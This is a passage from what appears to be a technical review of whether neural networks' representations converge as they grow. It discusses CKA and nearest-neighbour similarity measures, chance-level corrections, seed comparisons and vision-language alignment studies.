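Similarity doesn't always keep rising as networks grow. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets up to ten times the standard width or up to 164 layers deep on CIFAR-10, with ten seeds for each size. They used CKA to compare the layers within each network. In the largest networks, they found a long run of layers with almost identical representations, which they call a block structure.

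A smaller network of 38 layers had no such block, and comparing networks trained from two seeds gave much the same pattern as comparing one network with itself. The wide and deep networks had a block in every seed, but the representations inside it were highly dissimilar between seeds. Layers outside the block were still somewhat similar.

Added capacity therefore made part of the representation less similar across networks, even as performance improved. Among the 38-layer networks, accuracy rose from 93.8% at the standard width to 95.7% at ten times that width. Accuracy and similarity rose together in the experiment by Morcos and colleagues, but this result shows that they do not always do so. Depth may be one reason for the different outcomes, since the earlier networks had 11 convolutional layers and the wide ones here had 14 to 38, but neither experiment tests this.

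Inside a block, a single direction accounts for most of the variance and passes from layer to layer almost unchanged. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this direction, the block nearly disappeared. CKA weights high-variance directions so heavily that one of them can hide agreement in all the others. Suppose two networks share four directions, each with a variance of 1, and each network also has one unshared direction with a variance of 10. Their CKA is 4/(4 + 10²) ≈ 0.04, although it would be 1 without the unshared directions. Two blocks with a low CKA may therefore still share structure outside their dominant directions.

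The layers in a block also seem to contribute little to the network's accuracy. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers hardly improved within a block, and deleting some of these layers had little effect on accuracy. Networks trained from different seeds may therefore differ most where they have spare capacity. This makes the differences less important for performance, but they are still a problem for the claim that added capacity makes representations converge.

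### How much data is sufficient

Whether a block appears depends on a network's capacity relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on a fraction of the images, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, deep networks needed more layers before a block appeared. Task difficulty may therefore matter as well as the number of examples.

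Huh and colleagues state the capacity hypothesis with the condition "under sufficient data". These experiments suggest that larger models need more data to meet that condition. A set of images may be large enough for a network of standard width but too small for one ten times as wide. If researchers keep enlarging a network without adding data, the hypothesis may eventually no longer apply.

Testing the hypothesis requires a way to judge whether the data are sufficient without looking at similarity. If disagreement between seeds counted as proof of too little data, no experiment could contradict the hypothesis. Test accuracy is not an obvious choice, because the very wide networks were more accurate than the narrow ones despite their blocks.

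Increasing the data along with capacity would satisfy the proviso, but the data alone could then produce the convergence, as the multitask argument predicts. A better test would vary width at each of several fixed amounts of data, staying below the widths at which blocks appear.

### Collections of finished models

Most of the evidence on larger models comes from networks that others had already trained. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by their mKNN scores on 1,000 photographs of places. They measured competence by training linear classifiers on each model's representation for 19 tasks, and counted a task as solved if the accuracy was at least 80% of the best in the collection. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

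This comparison ranks models by competence, and the make-up of the collection leaves size a small role:

| Models | Number | What differs among them |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49 | Training images |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | Training images |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Vision transformers | 17 | Size, training images and objective |

Sixty of the 78 models are trained networks with one of two architectures, and those with the same architecture differ only in their training images, many of which are synthetic. A ResNet-18 that learned from artificial patterns could easily do worse on photographs and also group them in unusual ways. The trend for stronger models to be more alike could therefore arise among networks of the same size. Only the vision transformers cover a range of sizes, and their data and objectives differ too.

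To compare vision and language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They ranked the language models by how well they predicted a sample of web text. Larger models tend to predict text better, so size tends to increase with rank, but the families also differ in their training data and methods. For each pair of models, they compared the available layers and kept the highest similarity score.

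At the best score, 0.16, an image and its caption shared on average only 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This is far more than the roughly 0.1 that two random sets of ten would share, although choosing the best pair of layers also raises the score that unrelated models would get.

Other factors also changed the score. CLIP, a vision model that learns from images paired with text, aligned better with language models than other vision models, but lost some of this advantage after further training on image labels. Replacing short captions with more detailed ones raised the scores without any change to the models.

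The trend also depends on how one measures alignment. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they first used CKA, even among image models or among text models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a similar result from 2026, in which trends with scale largely disappeared for global similarity but remained for neighbourhood similarity.

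If the large models in a collection of language models come from fewer families than the small ones, similarity can also appear to rise with size even though the cause is family. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares 23 models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and finds that pairs from the same family tend to have a higher CKA. Models in one family often share an architecture, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) and much of their training data.

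### Language models trained from several seeds

Training each language model several times with different seeds avoids the problem of family. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released models from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All 50 models were trained on the same large collection of English documents. Within each size, the seed changed only the starting weights and how the documents were combined into batches.

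The paper concludes that representations remain similar across seeds, but it doesn't compare the kernels of two seeds. The researchers trained probes on each model for seven tasks, such as identifying parts of speech or the topic of a text. The results followed consistent paths across seeds, and larger models generally scored higher. But two models can have equal probe scores and different kernels, since a linear probe can undo a stretch of the representation.

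van der Wal and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions that two probes use, with smaller angles meaning greater similarity. They applied this to successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model at different stages of training. The angle fell to about 20° by the end, which shows that each model's representation was settling down. It doesn't show that models from different seeds settled on the same representation.

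Van der Wal and colleagues compared how models trained from different seeds answered multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed near that level until training ended at step 143,000. Most of the improvement in accuracy came after step 1,000, so the models became more capable while agreeing less. The researchers cite earlier findings that language models first rely mainly on how common each word is and later use context more. Early reliance on word frequency would explain why models from different seeds agree before they have learned much.

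A comparison of representations across these sizes would also have to account for unusual runs. Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in their loss and were outliers in accuracy. Including them could make the largest models look less alike on average, even if the other eight had converged on similar representations.

The closest measurement of internal similarity on Pythia models concerns a single feature, attention heads that look back at the previous token. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) records the strongest previous-token attention in any head at each training checkpoint, then compares these values across seeds and model sizes.

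On this measure, the seeds of the 14-million-parameter model formed a tight group far from models of other sizes. Seeds of the larger models were more spread out but closer to models of other sizes. The ratio of the distance between sizes to the spread within one size fell from 11.4 for the smallest model to 3.37 at 70 million parameters and 2.42 at 160 million.

The smallest models thus showed a distinct pattern, somewhat like Kornblith and colleagues' narrow image classifiers. But the greater spread among larger models contrasts with the usual finding that wider networks trained from different seeds are more alike. The two results need not conflict, since the timing of one kind of attention head is weak evidence of how a model represents its inputs.

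### Untrained networks as a baseline

A high similarity score can also come from what networks have in common before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared the representations at the last token of each problem. For 14 of the models, they also compared versions with random weights.

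| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike on both measures. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture, and that training makes models less alike. This contradicts a simple reading of the platonic representation hypothesis, in which networks start out different and become more alike through training.

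Untrained networks can agree because random weights in a wide layer roughly preserve the inner products between its inputs, so two problems that share many words can get similar vectors in any of the networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained image classifiers had little similarity to untrained ones. This does not contradict the new result, because training can move two networks far from their starting points whether or not those starting points were alike.

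Weaknesses in the comparison make the difference between 0.864 and 0.612 hard to interpret. The trained models scored much higher in several of the paper's other measurements. Their CKA was 0.897 on problems that most of the models failed, 0.830 on problems that most of them solved, and 0.944 in the middle layers. It averaged 0.875 before the point at which a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct, but only 0.274 after it.

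These numbers don't strictly contradict 0.612, because the CKA of a whole data set need not equal the average over its parts. However, the paper doesn't state which layers the comparison with untrained models uses, or how the researchers chose the random weights. The trained models' score in the middle layers is higher than the untrained models' 0.864, so the order might reverse for some layers. CKA without a correction for chance can also be too high with only 800 inputs and thousands of units per layer. The neighbour scores make it less likely that this bias explains the whole result.

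The higher CKA on problems the models failed is also surprising if convergence reflects a better model of the world. Usama and Chang found this pattern in three of the four subjects, although the difference was negligible for common sense. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. But Usama and Chang compared different problems given to the same models, so their result does not contradict the finding that more competent models are more alike.

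The study provides even less evidence about capacity. Its models differ in their data, tokenizers, architectures and training methods, and Usama and Chang report no trend in similarity with size. They added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters to check whether the effect of difficulty persisted. CKA was then 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones, almost the same as before. Two models from different families are not enough to show how similarity changes with size.

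An untrained baseline is still useful for comparing networks of different sizes. If averaging over more units makes untrained networks more alike as they get wider, some of that similarity could carry over to trained networks. Researchers would then have to measure the baseline at each width before attributing a rise in similarity to learning.

### Different sizes at the same loss

A direct test of capacity would use the same data for every size, match the networks' losses, and measure the similarity of their representations. The main comparisons each lack at least one of these features:

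| Comparison | Same data | Matched loss across sizes | Compares representations between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues, width | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kornblith and colleagues, width | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, seeds at each size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, wide and deep networks | Yes | Similar accuracy only | Yes |
| Huh and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
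| van der Wal and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Usama and Chang | No | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, language models | Yes | Nearly | No |

The width experiment by Nielsen and colleagues also held the data fixed but not the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest by comparing wide and deep networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. Layers at the same relative depth had similar representations if neither network had a block, but representations inside a block differed between networks. However, a wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one differ in shape, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capacity.

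Researchers could fill this gap by training networks from several seeds at each width on the same data and comparing checkpoints with equal loss on held-out examples. If larger networks are more alike only because they get closer to an optimum, the effect of width should largely disappear in this comparison. If it remains, something else must contribute, such as a stronger implicit bias or averaging over more units. Comparing untrained networks of the same widths would help distinguish these two explanations.

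## How much of the measured rise comes from the measure

Two unrelated networks can get a high similarity score by chance, and with some measures this chance score rises with the size of the networks. A rise with size is evidence of convergence only if it exceeds the rise that unrelated networks would show. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces the inflation to the width of the layers and the number of layers compared.

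### Scores for unrelated networks

CKA compares kernels including the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Suppose a layer has many independent features of equal variance. The vectors for any two inputs are then similar in length and almost perpendicular, so the kernel is large on the diagonal and small everywhere else. An unrelated network of the same kind has nearly the same kernel, so CKA rates the two as similar even though all they share is that each input is most like itself.

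Shi and colleagues give the exact chance level. If one pairs each input in network A with a random input in network B, the average CKA over all such pairings is

chance CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1), where P = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

Here n is the number of inputs and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a network's centred kernel. The participation ratio P is the effective number of directions in which the inputs vary. For d independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, P is about nd/(n + d), so the CKA expected by chance between two such layers of width d is about d/(n + d).

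The average mKNN overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), because a random set of k neighbours contains any given input with that probability. This chance level does not depend on the width of the layer.

| Width d | CKA, 1,024 inputs | CKA, 10,000 inputs | mKNN (k = 10), 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

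Real layers usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers chance CKA. If a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance, P is close to 1 and chance CKA is close to 1/(n − 1), however wide the layer is.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* questions whether random geometry explains why wider models score higher on CKA, because trained representations are far from random. It proposes that a wider layer lets the directions that encode different attributes be closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less and the models agree more. In 30 models, the attribute directions became closer to perpendicular with width, while the raw vectors did not. This would be a real benefit of capacity, but CKA scores would still need a correction, because the formula above holds for any kernel, random or trained.

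### The best of many layers

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues kept the best score over the available pairs. The highest of many chance scores is usually above their average, and deeper models provide more pairs. If M is the number of pairs, μ the average chance score and σ a measure of its spread, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

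μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, and two with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920. The second term of the bound is only about 16% larger in the deeper case, so depth alone adds little if σ stays the same. But deeper models also tend to be wider, so their layers start from a higher chance level.

### Correcting scores by shuffling

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose estimates the chance level from the models' own representations. For a vision model and a language model it works as follows:

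1. Score every pair of layers on correctly matched images and captions, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, add s to the list of results, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
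5. Replace s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

After correction, a perfect score stays at 1, and unrelated models score above zero at most 5% of the time. Suppose two small models have a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, while two large ones have a raw CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.82. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.17, so the higher threshold accounts for the whole apparent rise.

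Step 3 matters because the search for the best pair of layers has to be repeated on the shuffled data. In a test on random data with up to 128 layers per model, correcting each pair's score before taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores. Correcting the maximum itself removed this effect.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the vision-language comparison by Huh and colleagues on the same 1,024 captioned images. They paired 12 language models from the same three families with 17 vision models from five families, which gave 204 pairs. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so for independent features of equal variance the chance CKA would range from 0.16 to 0.89. For each score, they computed the correlation with the language models' ability before and after the correction:

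| Score | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA (CKA restricted to shared neighbours) | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

They conclude that the convergence in neighbourhoods is real, but that the convergence in global structure largely disappears after correction. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances also showed no alignment once corrected, so the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Comparisons of video and language models gave similar results, although mKNN rose with language ability only for the larger video models. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships, and present it as a refinement of the platonic one, since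 identical geometry would imply identical neighbours.

The correction weakens the original hypothesis less than the fall in CKA suggests. Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA and based their case on mKNN, which the correction leaves almost unchanged. A correlation of 0.45 is also well above zero. Gröger and colleagues caution that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they report whether there is evidence of convergence, not proof of it. The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several photographs of one building, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

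The shuffling correction removes only the similarity that remains when the two networks' inputs no longer match. If two untrained networks both give similar vectors to problems that share many words, shuffling destroys the resulting similarity between the networks, so the correction doesn't remove it and their corrected score is still positive. A corrected score above zero therefore shows that two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways. Showing that they learned to do so also requires a comparison with untrained networks.

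### When the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, and they may not be the ones that match best. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.70 and a chance level of 0.30, and another pair has a CKA of 0.66 and a chance level of 0.65. The maximum is 0.70 and the threshold is about 0.65, so the corrected score is 0.14. If the first pair were corrected with its own chance level, it would score 0.57.

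They measured how CKA changes with model size in four families of language models, using the rank correlation between size and score, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Parameters | Raw maximum | Corrected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

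The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the corrected trend had the same sign as the raw one in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the CKA trend as settled, but the evidence for a real trend is also thin. With only three sizes each in LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, no trend within those families could be statistically significant. The results also depend on how one prepares the vectors. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before scaling each vector to length one. With the cutoff, and after subtracting the average chance score, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without the cutoff, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The mKNN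 trend can therefore survive the correction for chance and still reverse with a minor change in processing.

### The older width experiments

Several of the earlier comparisons of image classifiers from different seeds used the same number of features at every network width. Morcos and colleagues sampled 128 units from each network. Nielsen and colleagues compared two-dimensional representations, and Roeder and colleagues compared 64-dimensional ones, while varying only the hidden layers before them. With the number of features fixed, the chance formula gives about the same level at every width, whatever the number of images. Chance therefore does not explain the rise in similarity in these experiments.

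Chance could explain part of the rise in CKA that Kornblith and colleagues measured, since their layers did become wider. A chance CKA of 0.9 would require 90,000 independent features of equal variance on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but only 2,304 on a batch of 256. A convolutional layer can have tens of thousands of values per image, because each unit has a value at every position, but values at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, so the effective number of directions is much smaller. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain scores close to 1 on thousands of images.

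Two of their other findings are hard to explain by chance. CKA nearly always matched a layer to the one at the same position in another network, which a general inflation of scores would not produce. Narrow networks also resembled one another more than they resembled the widest network, whereas chance alone would make them score higher with the widest network. For example, if narrow layers vary along 50 effective directions and wide ones along 800, the chance CKA on 10,000 images is 0.005 between two narrow networks and 0.02 between a narrow and a wide one.

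Unrelated features raise CKA, so they can't explain the disagreement that Nguyen and colleagues found inside the blocks of very large networks either. The language-model comparison by Usama and Chang is more vulnerable to this effect. With their 800 problems, a layer of 4,096 independent features would have a chance CKA of 0.84, close to the 0.864 they found for untrained models. But their neighbour scores are far above chance, so the untrained models did share some structure.

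### Neighbourhoods in larger collections

The agreement that survives correction was measured on each input's ten nearest neighbours, about 1% of a collection of 1,024 inputs. In a collection this small, even the nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to the input. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agreement holds for closer neighbours. It uses the same 1,024 captioned images as queries but searches for their neighbours among up to 1 million images from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web.

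For the vision model DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, mKNN fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million images with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The score stayed stable when k was always 1% of the number of images. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding images does not automatically cause such a fall.

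For example, suppose the 1,024 inputs fall into 16 equal groups, and two models agree on the groups but order the members of each group independently. Both models choose an input's ten neighbours from the same 63 candidates, so the expected score is 10/63, or 0.16. This is as high as the best score Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models. If 15 million images fall into the same 16 groups, the score for ten neighbours drops to about 0.00001, while the score for the nearest 1% is still 0.16.

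The measured score of 0.008 is much higher than 0.00001, which suggests some agreement within groups. But Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches remaining in the larger collections were near-duplicate images their filter had missed. They therefore interpret the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found as agreement on broad categories.

Shi and colleagues add that keeping k fixed as the collection grows tests agreement at shorter distances, so the two scores measure different things. They measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling of the set lowered the score by about a third when a vision model was paired with a language model, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1% for Pythia models that differed only in their seed. For unrelated models, each doubling would halve the score. Vision and language models thus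 share more than a few broad groups, but their agreement weakens steadily as the comparison becomes finer. Networks from different seeds agree about equally well at every scale in this range, though only one model size was tested.

The tendency of stronger language models to be more similar to DINOv2 also depends on how many images and neighbours are compared. The trend was clear on the original 1,024 images. Among 1 million images, it was absent for the ten nearest neighbours but present for the nearest 10,000. So the evidence that stronger models agree more concerns coarse structure.

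Even the coarse trend may be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' own average did. On two measures closer to next-word prediction, the older trend partly continued. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the researchers did not test newer vision models with the newer language models, so the vision models could still be what limits the similarity.

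Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions raised the agreement between vision and language models, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA reached 83–92% of the level found between two vision models, but the rank correlation of all pairwise distances reached only 51–58%. CKA gives most of its weight to a few dominant directions, and the models agree best on those. mKNN fell when images had several captions or captions had several images, but the researchers attribute this to mKNN itself, which assumes that each image has one matching text.

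### Neighbours and distances

Unlike mKNN, CKA takes account of both distant inputs and exact distances, so comparing the two scores mixes the effects of these differences. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by introducing a global score that ignores exact distances. The score counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

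They then made both scores stricter by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well its length agrees in the two models:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ).

D_A and D_B are the distances in the two models after scaling, and τ here sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 for τ = 0.01.

The researchers used the same 204 model pairs and the same correction, with 500 shuffles per pair. At τ = 0.1, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score kept 35%. A stricter score has to be lower, so the more important result is the rank correlation between model size and similarity within each family:

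| Tolerance | Neighbours, language-model size | Neighbours, vision-model size | Tree, language-model size | Tree, vision-model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 0.913 | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.889 |
| τ = 1 | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.645 | 0.850 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.376 | 0.707 | 0.388 | 0.722 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.623 | 0.353 | 0.590 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.293 | 0.363 | 0.128 | −0.174 |

Shrinking every score by the same factor would not change these correlations. All four fell significantly between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001, and You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. The strictest settings are weak evidence for this, because at τ = 0.0001 a difference of 0.1% makes the weight almost zero, so small errors could hide a real trend. At τ = 0.1, the correlation with language-model size already fell by more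 than half, while the correlation with vision-model size barely changed for neighbours. So the conclusion is better supported for larger language models than for larger vision models.

The claim of global convergence is also weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so the tree score largely measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all model pairs, but they showed no established trend with size.

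### What agreement on neighbours leaves open

The findings of the four papers on vision and language models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shi and colleagues rank the possible tests by strength, so that any pair of models that passes a stronger test also passes a weaker one. Two models that agree exactly on all distances also agree on the order of the distances, and two that agree on the order have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement at the strongest level, but the main evidence for it comes from mKNN, a test near the weakest level.

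This ranking holds for exact agreement but can fail when models agree only partially, as real models do. If the groups in the 16-group example are compact and both models place them in the same positions, CKA is close to 1 even though the models share only 16% of their neighbours. Koepke and colleagues found roughly this pattern on ImageNet, with high global similarity but poor agreement on close neighbours.

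Two findings remain for the capacity hypothesis to explain. Wider image classifiers trained from different seeds have more similar representations, even when the comparison uses a fixed number of features. Larger language models also share more of their coarse neighbourhoods with vision models, even after correcting for chance. However, width and depth increase with size within each language model family, so correcting the measurement does not isolate capacity as the cause of the second finding.

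Models with similar neighbours can still order the distances between inputs differently, and no respacing of those distances would make them match. Shi and colleagues found this in 136 pairs of trained vision and language models. After a straight-line fit from one model's squared distances to the other's, allowing any increasing curve explained only about a tenth of a percent more of the discrepancy. In the contrastive model they analysed, by contrast, the order of distances is the same and only the spacing differs.

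Even a perfect neighbour score could leave the large-scale arrangement of inputs undetermined. Suppose the 16 groups of 64 inputs sit at equal distances around a circle, with each group compact enough that every input's ten nearest neighbours lie inside it. Moving whole groups to new positions changes no input's neighbours, so mKNN with k = 10 stays at 1. There are about 650 billion different orders around the circle, and by the chance formula two random orders have an average CKA of only 2/15, or 0.13. A larger network could preserve all these neighbourhoods and still arrive at any of those orders.
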